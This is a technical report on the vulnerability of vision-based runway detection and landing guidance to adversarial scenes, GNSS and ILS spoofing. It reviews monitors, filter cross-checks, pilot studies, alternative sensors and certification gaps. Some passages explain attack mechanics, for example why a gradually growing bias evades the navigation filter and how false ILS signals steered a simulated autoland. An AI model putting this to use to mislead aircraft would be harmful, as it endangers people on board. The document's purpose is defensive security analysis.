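Zouzou and colleagues tested two detectors on LARD images, enlarging each predicted box by either a fixed number of pixels or a fraction of its size. They set α = 0.3, which means at least 70 per cent of the enlarged boxes should contain the whole runway. Between 73.9 and 77.1 per cent did, with an average margin of 7 to 12 pixels a side. Before the enlargement, both detectors scored above 96 per cent on a standard overlap test, but only about 1 per cent on a stricter version that also required the box to contain the whole runway. Enlarging the boxes raised the stricter score to between 53 and 57 per cent.

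A guarantee of 70 per cent is far too weak for landing, and a stronger one requires many more calibration images. Because the method divides the allowed failure rate, α, among four sides, it needs at least 4/α − 1 images to produce a finite margin. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that is 399,999 images, more than three times as many as in LARD 2.0. The margins would also grow, so the runway would occupy fewer pixels after the software shrank the picture.

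The guarantee is also an average over all images, so the detector can fail in every image of one approach and still meet it by doing well enough on others. It covers only the box, not the pose. In the example of the displaced edge, the enlarged box could contain the whole runway while the next stage still measured the false edge.

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the statistics. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing a scene because it causes a larger error than usual. Margins based on clean runways then carry no guarantee, and the software cannot detect this from the margins themselves. Zouzou and colleagues mention variants of the method that remain valid under adversarial changes, but only up to a set size, as with robustness proofs.

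### Images unlike the training images

Most of these checks assume ordinary conditions, so it would help to detect images that are out of the ordinary. Dario and colleagues tested three checks on a runway detector. The first uses data from other sensors to reject an image if the aircraft's position or orientation is outside the approach cone. The second measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects the image if these values are rare in the training images. The third rejects an image if the values in the detector's last layer are unlike those that accompanied correct detections in training.

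The detector was wrong in 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic test images. The table shows the checks' results as a share of all images.

| Check | Wrong detections caught | Correct detections rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and orientation | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Picture properties | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Detector's internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three together | 9.7% | 31.1% |

Together, the three checks caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected nearly a third of all images unnecessarily. Dario and colleagues say the system would not be available often enough for safety-critical use.

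They then damaged the images artificially. The check on picture properties rejected almost every image with added random noise, even at the mildest level. It did badly with a medium-strength frosted-glass effect, which made the detector fail in 38.6 per cent of images. The check caught only 6 of those 38.6 percentage points.

The team did not test adversarial examples, but expects them to look ordinary and relies on the third check to detect them. A false line along one edge would barely change the brightness or colour of the whole picture, so the second check would probably miss it. The team's method of counting errors is also unsuitable for this problem. It counted a detection as correct if the predicted and real boxes overlapped by at least 70 per cent, and the box around the misread runway in the example overlaps by 90 per cent. If a monitor had rejected that box, the rejection would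 have counted as a false alarm.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) tested an image monitor on simulated taxiing. The monitor used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it was trained only on clear mornings, it reconstructed images from other weather less accurately, and a large reconstruction error made the aircraft brake to a stop. More than 80 per cent of the runs it interrupted would otherwise have ended in failure. An aircraft in the air cannot stop, so a false alarm there would force a go-around or a switch to another guidance source.

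*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) describes a monitor that flags images likely to lead to failure, rather than images that are merely unfamiliar. The researchers simulated TaxiNet from many starting positions and labelled each image by whether the aircraft later left the runway. They trained the monitor on 240,000 of these images, covering 20,000 positions in each of 12 conditions. It learned that some scenes that were dangerous by day were safe at night, when the runway lights helped TaxiNet. Several flagged images contained ordinary runway markings, which suggests that even genuine markings can cause the network to make errors. Because the monitor learned from failures in ordinary scenes, it may not recognise a failure caused by a false marking.

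To test a monitor properly, engineers need image sequences in which they know the exact error throughout. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that LARD and similar datasets consist mainly of separate images, without controlled disturbances or a continuous record of the aircraft's true position. Its simulator supplies both, along with motion-sensor data, for developing monitors for approaches in very poor visibility. Engineers could use such a simulator to draw a false edge at a known distance from the real one and measure how far the aircraft drifts before a monitor raises the alarm.

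## Would other instruments or the pilots catch the error?

When one runway edge appears 5 metres out of place, the four-corner test usually misses the error unless another instrument supplies the height. Other instruments can also check the aircraft's sideways position directly, although this check is weakest where a camera is most useful. A pilot can also look out of the window. Both checks catch large errors far more reliably than small ones.

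### How far a measurement may stray

Before each camera measurement arrives, the navigation filter predicts where the aircraft should be. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, from which the software calculates how the aircraft has moved. GNSS and ILS supply position, and a barometer or radio altimeter supplies height. The filter rejects the camera's measurement if it differs too much from the prediction:

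reject if |measured − predicted| > k × √(σc² + σp²)

Here σc is the standard deviation of the camera's error, and σp is the standard deviation of the prediction's error. The formula adds their squares on the assumption that the two errors are independent. The multiplier k sets the false-alarm rate. A value of 3.29 rejects 0.1 per cent of good measurements, counting errors in either direction.

Suppose the camera's sideways uncertainty is 1 metre and the prediction's is 1.5 metres. The combined uncertainty is √(1 + 2.25), or about 1.8 metres, and the limit is 3.29 times that, or about 5.9 metres. The 2.5-metre error from the earlier example would exceed this limit in only about 3 per cent of images. An error of 5.9 metres would exceed it in half of them, and an error of 10 metres in about 99 per cent. Lowering the limit to 2.5 metres would catch smaller errors more often, but the filter would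 also reject about 17 per cent of good measurements.

The result also depends on the quality of the other instruments. The Florida flight tests used an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres for the GPS track. If that figure is a standard deviation, the limit rises to 33 metres, and an aircraft could leave a 45-metre-wide runway before the filter rejected anything.

### Why a small or slow bias gets through

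With uncertainties of 1 and 1.5 metres, the filter gives an accepted camera measurement a weight of

K = σp² / (σp² + σc²) = 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.69

A 2.5-metre measurement error therefore shifts the estimate by about 1.7 metres. If the next image contains the same error, the residual is about 0.8 metres, so the filter is even less likely to reject the measurement.

A bias that grows gradually is even harder to catch. If it grows by 10 centimetres from one image to the next and K stays the same, the residual settles at 0.1/0.69 metres, or about 14 centimetres, however large the bias becomes. Khazraei and colleagues used a gradual drift in their simulated drone attack for the same reason.

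Designers can make such a drift visible by having the software compare the camera's position estimate, over many images, with a second estimate that never uses the camera. Averaging 100 images would reduce the camera's random error from 1 metre to 10 centimetres, provided the errors are independent. But GNSS errors often change slowly, so averaging may not reduce the second estimate's error. If that error stays at 1.5 metres, the limit falls only from 5.9 to 4.9 metres, and a steady bias of 2.5 metres still usually passes the check.

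Inertial sensors alone cannot keep the second estimate accurate for long. A sideways speed error of 0.3 metres a second puts the position estimate off by almost 5 metres after 16 seconds, roughly the time an aircraft takes to descend the last 60 metres.

Even when the software detects a disagreement, it may be unable to identify which source is wrong. With three independent sources, it can reject the one that differs from the other two, but with only two, the safe response is to withdraw the guidance. A filter that always favors GNSS would reject a correct camera measurement whenever someone spoofed the satellite signals.

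### Losing the cross-check

A camera is most useful where ILS is missing or GNSS has failed, but those are the two instruments best able to check its estimate of the aircraft's sideways position.

| Working on the approach | Check on the camera's sideways position |
|---|---|
| ILS and GNSS | Two sources, so the software can identify one faulty source |
| ILS only | One source, which can itself be false |
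| GNSS only | One source, which can itself be false |
| Neither | Inertial sensors, for a short time |

In the last case, a height measurement still makes the width check possible, though not for an error that shifts both edges equally.

GNSS failures are now common. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airline trade association IATA, gives a provisional rate of 57.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 28.1 in 2021. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, April 2026) cites a researcher's estimate that interference affects about 900 flights a day.

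Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position and the crew usually notices. Spoofing sometimes triggers no cockpit warning, and IATA considers it the greater safety risk. Many cases happen near airports. According to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which relays an *Aviation Week* article, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. The foundation campaigns for backup navigation systems, so it has an interest in stressing the problem.

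Some measures of GNSS interference have fallen. Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, report more spoofing events worldwide, but these affected a smaller share of flight time in 2025 than in 2024. Latvia recorded 848 cases of GPS interference from January to October 2026, 27.7 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026). It had recorded 26 in all of 2022.

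In November 2025, aircraft using GPS-based procedures to approach runway 10 at Delhi reported spoofing, and some navigation systems showed positions that were wrong by up to 60 nautical miles. *Centre confirms GPS spoofing at Delhi, other major airports; orders probe* (Goreja, 2025) quotes the aviation minister as saying that the opposite runway ends, which had conventional radio aids, kept working. A camera would have been useful on runway 10, but GPS could not have been used to check it. More than 400 flights were also delayed that month, but investigators traced those delays to a fault in a message system, according to ABP Live's *GPS Spoofing Hits Indian Airports* (2025).

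GPS interference disrupted satellite-based approaches to Amsterdam for about 20 minutes on 9 November 2026. Seven aircraft bound for Schiphol reported problems, and all landed safely with help from air traffic controllers. According to UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026), the Dutch air traffic service said deliberate jamming was the likely cause, and its Belgian counterpart said aircraft that cannot make a satellite-based approach can use ILS instead. A small airfield may not have ILS.

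Interference can also affect a landing far from its source. IATA found that receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover, so an aircraft may arrive without GNSS at an airport where the signals are good.

### Backups that depend on GNSS

An instrument provides an independent check only if GNSS does not influence it. Thubron's *Aircraft GPS spoofing problem grows as aviation industry fails to agree* describes cases in the Middle East in which spoofing also affected the aircraft's inertial reference system. Inertial sensors do not receive radio signals, but many navigation computers use GNSS to correct the sensors' drift, and false corrections make the result wrong.

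Romano and colleagues simulated an autonomous F-16 fighter aircraft that received false satellite-navigation (GNSS) positions moving in circles or polygons. Only versions that also took their heading from the false GNSS data crashed, although false positions could still send versions with an independent heading off course. The simulation had no cross-checks or sensor errors, so it cannot predict how often a real aircraft would crash. It does show why designers should trace each input to its source before counting it as a backup.

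Older radio aids don't depend on GNSS but may be too imprecise to catch the error. Distance measuring equipment (DME) gives an aircraft its distance from ground stations, and two or more distances fix its position. According to an abstract quoted in RNT Foundation's *European Aviation Action Plan for GNSS Interference*, nobody has demonstrated that this backup meets the strictest requirements that GNSS can support, so DME is unlikely to reveal a camera error of a few metres.

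The *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (EASA and EUROCONTROL, February 2026) assumes that GNSS interference will continue for the foreseeable future. In very severe cases, interference has disrupted the flights that calibrate ground-based radio aids. The plan aims to contain the problem for at least three years while manufacturers develop better receivers, so a landing system designed now should be able to cope with losing GNSS.

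### False radio guidance in a flight simulator

ILS is independent of GNSS, but an attacker can imitate it too, because nothing in the signal proves that it came from the airport. An ILS receiver compares the strength of two tones, which are equally strong on the centreline, while to either side one of them is stronger.

In *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019) showed in the laboratory that false signals could control the deviation displayed by aviation-grade receivers. They then connected the attack to a flight simulator, where the automatic landing function followed the false guidance. The simulated aircraft touched down between 18 and more than 50 metres from the intended point. An 18-metre sideways offset would exceed the 16.5 metres that the airliner in the earlier example has to spare on a 45-metre-wide runway.

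The attack continuously adjusted its signal to the aircraft's position, which the team assumed the attacker knew. The team tested no real aircraft and had not yet studied how pilots would respond, although a licensed pilot flew approaches in the simulator set-up and gave feedback. The result shows that an automatic landing can follow false guidance off the runway, but not how often a crew would step in.

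Sathaye and colleagues argue that encrypting or signing the ILS signal would not be enough, because an attacker could record a genuine signal and replay it. GPS is not a secure backup because an attacker can spoof it too. They suggest adapting methods that receivers use to detect GPS spoofing. They also propose a new positioning system that measures how long signals take to travel between the aircraft and ground stations, which limits how far away either can pretend to be. This system would require two-way communication, and they leave open whether it could serve many aircraft at once.

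An ILS attacker can set the measured deviation directly and change it during the approach. A mark on the ground is fixed in place and works only if it causes an error in the vision model's output. But once a wrong deviation reaches the autopilot, the aircraft responds the same way to either attack.

The comparison also suggests that a camera could check ILS without replacing it. In the worked example, an 18-metre disagreement is ten times the combined uncertainty, so a camera could easily reveal it. But crews depend most on ILS in low visibility, which would also hide the runway from an ordinary camera.

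### Thirty pilots and three false signals

In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) tested what pilots do when their instruments mislead them. Thirty pilots, all currently or recently qualified on the Airbus A320, each flew one practice flight and then three flights with a different attack on each. The first attack imitated a terrain warning near the ground, the second made nonexistent aircraft appear on a collision course, and the third moved the ILS glide path towards the far end of the runway.

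| False information | What the 30 pilots did |
|---|---|
| Terrain warning on approach | 20 went around on the first approach and 10 landed. In all, 12 switched the warning system off |
| Nearby aircraft | 26 reduced the alert level, and 11 of these ended with the system on standby. Two returned to the departure airport |
| Glide path too far along the runway | 26 went around on the first approach and 4 landed by eye |

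In the glide path test, the false path was 107 metres above the real one. On average, the pilots who broke off the approach did so about 280 metres above the ground, just over a minute before touchdown. Lights beside the runway showed them whether they were too high or too low, without relying on the radio signal.

Nine of the 26 pilots then switched to a satellite-based approach, which could have failed if someone had also interfered with GNSS. Eight kept using the ILS's lateral guidance because only the vertical guidance seemed wrong. They were right in this test, but an attacker might have changed both. Six flew the next approach by eye, two followed radar guidance from controllers and one used another radio beacon.

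The pilots did well, helped by clear weather and by knowing that the study was about cyber attacks. On the other hand, each flew without a real second crew member and with controls that differed from those in an Airbus cockpit. Some pilots said the false glide path would be hard to identify during an automatic landing, which would leave much less time to respond.

The test covered a large error in height, so its go-around rate does not apply to a small sideways error. From 60 metres up on the centreline, a pilot sees both edges of a 45-metre-wide runway lean about 21 degrees from vertical. At the same height but 15 metres to one side, one edge leans 32 degrees and the other 7, and a pilot in clear weather should notice. At 2.5 metres to one side, the angles are 23 and 18 degrees. Many pilots might miss that difference, or accept it because ordinary landings also vary by a few metres.

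An ILS needle would not make the smaller error obvious either. According to Sathaye and colleagues, the needle reaches the end of its scale at 2.5 degrees. If the ILS antenna is at the far end of a 3,000-metre runway, a sideways error of 2.5 metres moves the needle by only about 1.5 per cent of that range. A pilot is therefore a useful safeguard against errors that could take an aircraft off a wide runway, but a poor one against small errors that add to crosswind drift or matter on a narrow runway.

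### When the pilot only watches

A biased display wrongly shows the aircraft on the centreline, so a monitoring pilot can catch the error only by looking outside or at a second display that does not use the camera's estimate. The pilot must also have time to act. On the least demanding kind of ILS approach, the crew must see the runway by the time the aircraft is 60 metres above the ground, about 16 seconds before touchdown in the earlier example. On the most demanding kind, the limit can be as low as 15 metres, leaving about 4 seconds.

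False alarms weaken this safeguard. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told Hunt that repeated warnings caused by GPS interference were becoming normal and that crews might lose trust in safety systems. A similar effect appeared within a few approaches in the simulator study, where 12 pilots switched off the terrain warning and none of them would have trusted it later in the flight. A camera monitor should therefore wait for several consistent disagreements before it alerts the crew, although waiting uses some of the few seconds available.

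A remote pilot depends on what the aircraft transmits. If the remote pilot and the vision model use the same camera, dirt, glare or poor exposure can affect both. The video also arrives late and may lose detail in compression, and the radio link can fail. A separate camera would help. Video without the software's markings would also help, because a line drawn over the wrong edge could persuade the pilot that the software had found the right one.

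Without a pilot, the software has to decide whether to continue. It needs an independent source that can trigger a go-around, and the climb must not depend on the position the software has just rejected. This is a practical concern because a workshop presentation from ICAO (2026), the United Nations aviation agency, lists go-arounds in unexpected positions among the reported effects of GNSS interference. Inertial heading and a height measurement would be enough to begin the climb, but the aircraft would soon need another source to avoid terrain and other traffic.

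### A pattern that people can see

A pattern that misleads a neural network may look like a stain or a patch of light to a pilot. A pilot who still recognises the runway from its lights, markings and surroundings provides an independent check on the vision system.

A convincing false runway edge could mislead both the vision system and the pilots, particularly in haze or when the crew expects to see a line there. The stickers that diverted the Tesla were visible, but a driver would probably have overlooked them. A pilot who notices something odd also has to realize that it may be affecting the guidance. Pilots are therefore more likely to catch a pattern they can see, but they may still miss it, and they have no chance of seeing one in infrared light.

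### Infrared, radar and lidar

A second ordinary camera would record the same false pattern as the first, although it can reveal a dirty lens or a faulty sensor. A sensor that measures something other than visible light offers a more independent check. The expectations in the table are based on the physics of each sensor, not on evidence from attacks on a real runway.

| Sensor | Projected visible light | Painted false line | Main weakness on approach |
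|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal infrared camera | Little or no effect | Visible if it differs from the pavement in temperature or emits heat differently | Runway and grass sometimes look equally warm |
| Radar | No effect | Little effect | Coarse sideways detail |
| Lidar | Little effect | Visible by brightness, but not by height | Weak reflections from dark pavement |

A thermal camera records heat given off by the ground. Asphalt and grass warm and cool at different rates, so the runway often stands out even in darkness. But their temperatures can cross around morning and evening, and rain can also reduce the contrast. A near-infrared camera is less independent of an ordinary camera because both mainly record reflected light.

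Radar distinguishes the runway by its texture. Smooth pavement reflects most of the signal away from the aircraft, while rough grass sends more of it back, so the runway appears as a dark strip. Paint hardly changes this. Locating the runway's edge precisely is harder. The angular width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With a wavelength of 3 millimetres and an antenna half a metre wide, the beam is about 5 metres wide at a distance of 845 metres, and 30 metres wide at 5 kilometres. Software can often locate an edge to within less than one beam width, but this radar would still be better at revealing a shifted runway than a small bias.

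Lidar has much finer detail and records mainly the return of its own laser pulses, so light from a projector should have little effect on it. A painted line is almost flat, so it doesn't show up in the distance measurements. If the software also uses the brightness of the returns, a false line may look as real in the lidar data as in the camera image. Dark asphalt reflects little of the laser light back at a shallow angle, and fog weakens the return further.

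Airbus's ATTOL project used lidar alongside cameras and GNSS, so its success does not show how well lidar alone can locate a runway edge. Radar and lidar may also measure a different edge from the camera. Many runways have paved shoulders outside the painted edge lines, and a system that confused the painted line with the edge of the pavement would report an error of several metres where none existed. The runway database would need to contain both boundaries to prevent this.

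An additional sensor can also be attacked. The false terrain warnings in the pilots' study represented an attack on the radio altimeter, a simple radar that measures height. Smith and colleagues also cite warnings near an airport that investigators attributed to a nearby military radar. To mislead both a camera and a radar, an attacker would have to produce two false measurements that agreed, which is much harder than deceiving one sensor. This protects the aircraft only if the software compares the two estimates before merging them and has a safe response when they disagree.

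## What do certification rules and airport security cover?

Aircraft makers can add a radar or an independent height source to catch a misread runway, but they only have to include what the regulator requires. Regulators cover faults, mistakes and natural conditions, such as a broken sensor or low sun, under safety assurance, and deliberate harm under security assurance. A false line on a runway fits neither category well, because no equipment has failed and nobody has broken into the aircraft's computers.

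### Faults and intent

For a large airliner, engineers usually aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They reach this by combining parts that fail independently. If the guidance goes wrong once in 100,000 hours, and a separate monitor misses one such error in 10,000, an undetected error occurs once in a billion hours. But if both use the same camera, a false line placed by an attacker at a time of their choosing may mislead both at once.

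Security engineers look at how difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do. *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), by the US trade group Aerospace Industries Association, describes two assurance scales. Safety engineers give software a design assurance level, from D for minor consequences up to A for catastrophic ones, and security engineers use a similar scale of security assurance levels.

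Balduzzi and colleagues assign the Daedalean guidance and monitoring functions level C when the guidance advises a pilot and level A when it lands an aircraft without one. Because the levels depend on the consequences of a failure, an attack with the same consequences would justify equally strict development. But strict development helps only against conditions that someone has specified and tested.

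### The W-shaped process

Engineers traditionally develop aviation software in a V-shaped process, working down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then back up through tests of each part, each system and the whole aircraft. This process does not suit a neural network, because the network's behaviour comes from its training images and from millions of weights that nobody can review line by line.

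Daedalean and EASA therefore added a second V in the middle, which gives the process its W shape. The developer tests the trained network on the computers used for training, then again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its behaviour. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the process to the Daedalean prototype to see whether it could meet the intent of the FAA's certification rules. They describe the work as a detailed overview, not a full certification exercise.

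The process aims to guarantee that a network will work on images it has never seen. A typical guarantee has the form

P(error on new images − error on training images < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the permitted gap between the two average errors and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. More training images allow a smaller gap. The guarantee assumes that the training images are a fair sample of the conditions the system will meet, so the developer has to define those conditions first.

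In one example, from partway through the prototype's training, the process exposed a weakness. The network's median error in the vertical position of the vanishing point was 1.6 pixels on real training images and 16.8 pixels on runways left out of training. The network was also overconfident on those runways, where only 23 per cent of these errors fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with about 68 per cent expected. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some features of the training runways and needed further development.

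That check compared familiar runways with unfamiliar ones. The team used validation images because the project had no separate test set. The team also left tests of sensitivity to small disturbances to a full certification process.

### Where an altered scene would enter

The prototype's operating conditions include daylight, good visibility, a reasonably maintained hard surface, and clearly visible centreline and runway number markings. A runway with an extra line beside one edge could meet all of these conditions, so the guarantee would appear to cover it even if the training data contained nothing like it. If the developer excludes altered runways from the operating conditions, the guarantee does not apply to them, and the system has to recognise the alteration and withdraw its guidance.

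Adding a few altered images to the data would not solve the problem, because the guarantee applies to the average error. If the sideways error is 0.5 metres in 99,999 images and 10 metres in one altered image, that image raises the average by about a tenth of a millimetre. But someone who can recreate the alteration on a real runway could cause the 10-metre error on every approach.

Altered scenes therefore need their own requirements and pass marks. The right-hand column of the table lists suggested points where these could be added to the W-shaped process, though the suggestions are not part of the published process.

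| Step | What the developer does | How to include altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Defines the operating conditions and the accuracy needed | Name false edges, added marks and projected light, and set a limit on cross-track error for each |
| Data management | Collects, labels and checks images | Keep altered runways in separate sets, with some reserved for the final test |
| Training | Chooses and trains a network | Use some of the altered images, and check that accuracy on clean runways does not fall |
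| Verification after training | Tests the network on new images and studies its worst errors | Let a separate team attack the network with full knowledge of its defences |
| Verification on the aircraft's computer | Repeats the tests on the converted network | Repeat the attacks, with the filter and monitors running |
| Verification of requirements | Shows that the whole system meets its requirements | Run closed-loop tests and measure how far the aircraft moves before an alarm |

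Engineers could adapt a test by Balduzzi and colleagues, who blurred one small square of the runway image at a time and measured how much the computed pose changed. The network responded most strongly to the runway's corners and lines and to the horizon. Engineers could add false marks in a simulator in the same systematic way, although these would supply misleading information instead of removing information as blurring does.

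The safety analysis also needs to cover deliberate changes to the scene. Balduzzi and colleagues drew a fault tree, a diagram of possible causes, for wrong guidance without a warning. Its causes include wrong runway dimensions in the database, a wrong choice by the crew, and an object mistaken for a runway. An altered scene could lead to that last mistake, but the tree has no branch for someone causing it deliberately. Adding one would prompt engineers to ask which monitors the same alteration could also mislead.

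### Rules for machine learning in late 2026

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in November 2025 and invited comments. Under a 2024 concept paper, applicants should identify and address the security threats that machine learning introduces. Adversarial inputs are a well-known threat of this kind, so an applicant could hardly ignore them. But this general duty does not specify how large a false marking the system must withstand, or how to demonstrate that it does.

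According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a two-year research project by Airbus Protect and two French partners looked for concrete methods to show compliance with learning assurance. An agreed test for altered runways would be one such method.

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The Aerospace Industries Association noted that a draft of the roadmap did not specifically address cybersecurity and limited the first uses of AI to low-risk functions. A system that advises a pilot in clear weather fits that approach much better than one that lands an aircraft without a pilot. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates methods for testing such systems and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence. It covers work that ended in September 2024, so the methods may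 already be out of date. Neither document sets requirements for aircraft makers.

The most detailed requirements will probably come from industry. EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe, is writing a machine-learning standard with the US-based SAE International, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard of best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

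ED-324 is years late. In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected it by the end of 2022. A draft became available for comment on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In slides for an FAA meeting that month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. On 27 October 2026, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a draft and gave a new target of 31 December 2026.

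The same page lists a separate draft report, with the same target date, on information security in AI-based systems. The committee has therefore taken up deliberate attacks, but the page does not mention adversarial inputs or altered scenes. If only the separate report covers them, certification authorities will have to decide whether to treat it as a requirement or as background reading. A manufacturer designing a landing system now should settle this with the authority early, because adding an independent sensor late in a project is expensive.

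### Rules for deliberate attacks

The main security standard for aircraft is ED-202A in Europe and DO-326A in the United States. A companion standard, ED-203A/DO-356A, describes methods. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, EASA has accepted both since 2020 as a way to show compliance with its cybersecurity rules. The standards describe how a manufacturer can identify threats, assess their consequences and show that the protection is adequate.

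Certification rules make it difficult to say what counts as an attack. EASA requires aircraft systems to be protected from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could harm safety. This clearly covers someone who sends false data over a radio link or installs malicious software. The definition used with DO-326A excludes physical attacks, such as jamming. Paint on a runway does not interact electronically with the aircraft, and projected light reaches it only as part of the camera's view.

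An authority could reasonably argue that the camera is an interface and the false pattern is forged data, since forged radio signals count as attacks. But a manufacturer should not assume that an authority will adopt or reject this reading.

Europe also has security rules for organisations, called Part-IS. They have applied to manufacturers and airports since October 2025, and to airlines and maintenance companies since February 2026. EASA says they cover information and communication technology systems and data. They therefore cover runway databases but not the pavement.

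| Rules or standard | Deliberate attacks | An altered runway |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance on AI | General duty to address threats from machine learning | At most through that general duty |
| FAA roadmap for AI | Not specifically addressed in the draft | Not specifically addressed in the draft |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Separate report in preparation | Not mentioned in the public list of work |
| ED-202A/DO-326A | Yes, if electronic | Probably outside the definition |
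| Part-IS | Yes, against computer systems and data | No, except for the data that describe it |

### What industry and researchers say about cameras

In a February 2024 paper, the Aerospace Industries Association warned that the machine-learning standards then in preparation covered unintentional errors but not attacks. Members from GE Aerospace, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman wrote the paper and urged the standards committees to include security in the first edition, arguing that without it authorities might be unable to approve machine learning at all. They also considered the existing security standards insufficient by themselves.

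The paper mostly names threats to the model and its data. An attacker could tamper with the training data, introduce a bias, or extract the finished model to study it. The paper also describes "model bypassing", in which an attacker creates conditions that prevent the system from using the model. On an approach, the nearest equivalent would be a runway that the system fails to detect, rather than one it detects a few metres out of place. The paper does not discuss altered scenes, although it recommends a general list of machine-learning threats from the security group OWASP, and the first entry on that list is manipulated input.

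*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) reviews threats to electric air taxis and similar aircraft. Its summary of camera threats lists adversarial patches, optical deception, glare and poor lighting. The patches hide other aircraft, so the concern is collision rather than a biased runway position.

The survey suggests comparing camera images with lidar, detecting unusual images, and using networks designed to limit the influence of a patch. It also recommends vision-based navigation as a defence against false GPS signals. Both recommendations make sense, but a designer who relies on a camera to guard against false GPS signals also exposes the system to the threats listed for cameras. The summary supports including altered scenes in a risk assessment, but it does not rank the threats by likelihood, so it does not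 show how much weight to give them.

### Access, inspection and closure

Aircraft security rules mostly cover the aircraft's electronics, so protecting the runway surface is largely the airport's job. Airports with airline flights fence off the area where aircraft move, check the identity of people who enter, and escort visitors. These measures are meant to prevent sabotage, theft and collisions, but they also make it hard to paint or place anything on a runway. They are less effective against light, which can be projected from outside the fence.

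International standards require at least one daily inspection of the areas where aircraft move, and at least two where the runway is built for larger aircraft. Airport staff look for debris, damaged pavement, worn markings and failed lights. They would probably notice a large new line, but could more easily miss a smaller mark that resembles a repair or a rubber deposit, because they look for things that could damage an aircraft or confuse a pilot. An airport that accepts vision-based landings could give inspectors a current photograph of the markings to compare with the runway and ask them to report any unexplained mark.

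An inspection cannot find a projection after someone has switched it off, so crew reports and recordings from the landing system matter more. A crew that sees an unexpected light or marking should tell the controller, who can warn the next aircraft and send a vehicle to look. Crews already report GPS interference, and they could report a mismatch between the camera and other instruments the same way. A single mismatch may only be due to a dirty lens. If several aircraft report the same mismatch on the same runway, the cause is probably on the ground or in a database they share.

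The airport can then stop only vision-based landings on that runway or close it entirely. Closing it is safer if nobody knows the cause, but it delays traffic, and some aircraft may have to divert. Controllers radio approaching crews, and the airport issues a formal notice to pilots. For a longer closure, staff usually mark the runway with large crosses.

An automatic system must receive this information too. Balduzzi and colleagues require their system not to mistake a closed runway for an open one, but a runway that closed two minutes ago looks the same as it did when it was open. An aircraft without a pilot therefore needs a message from the ground that blocks the landing, and a way to confirm the message is genuine.

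Cyberattacks on airports are a separate problem. EASA reports that airports were the target of more than half of the recorded cyberattacks on aviation in late 2024, but most of these flooded computer systems with traffic. They show that airports attract attackers, but they aren't evidence that anyone has tried to alter a runway.

### Lasers and other lights

International standards also restrict light around airports. If a light on the ground could endanger aircraft, for example because it resembles runway lighting or dazzles pilots, the responsible authority must have it switched off, screened or changed. Protected zones around runways limit the strength of laser beams, most strictly near the runway. Organisers of outdoor laser shows in the United States notify the FAA in advance so it can assess the risk to aircraft.

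Aiming a laser at an aircraft is a crime in many countries, punishable by up to five years in prison in the United States and the United Kingdom. These laws help against dazzle but do not specifically address light projected onto the pavement. Broader laws against endangering an aircraft or trespassing at an airport may apply instead. Limits on laser strength protect human eyes, but a camera with a long exposure may respond to light that a pilot would hardly notice.

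Pilots reported 13,304 laser incidents to the FAA in 2023 and 12,840, or about 35 a day, in 2024, the latest year included here. These figures count reports rather than offenders, and exclude incidents that pilots did not notice or report.

The laser reports show that many people are willing to aim light at aircraft despite the risk of prison, but not that anyone can mislead a landing system. A hand-held laser that hits a cockpit produces glare, usually in brief flashes, whereas a projection attack needs a lasting false pattern. The number of laser incidents is therefore a poor estimate of the risk of a projection attack, though it is a good reason to test what a landing system does when its camera is dazzled.

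### Small airfields

Ground protection is weakest at many of the places where vision-based landing would be most useful. In the United States, only about a tenth of the roughly 5,000 airports open to the public hold the FAA certificate that regular airline flights require, and with it the duty to inspect daily. Many of the others have no control tower, and some lack a complete fence or permanent staff, so a pilot may be the first person to see the runway that day.

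The most remote strips may be unsuitable anyway, because Balduzzi and colleagues require a hard surface with visible markings, which rules out grass and gravel. That leaves small paved airfields, whose runways are often narrow. On a 23-metre-wide runway like the one in the Florida tests, a light aircraft whose outer wheels are 1.5 metres from its centreline has 10 metres to spare on each side, compared with 16.5 metres for the airliner in the earlier example.

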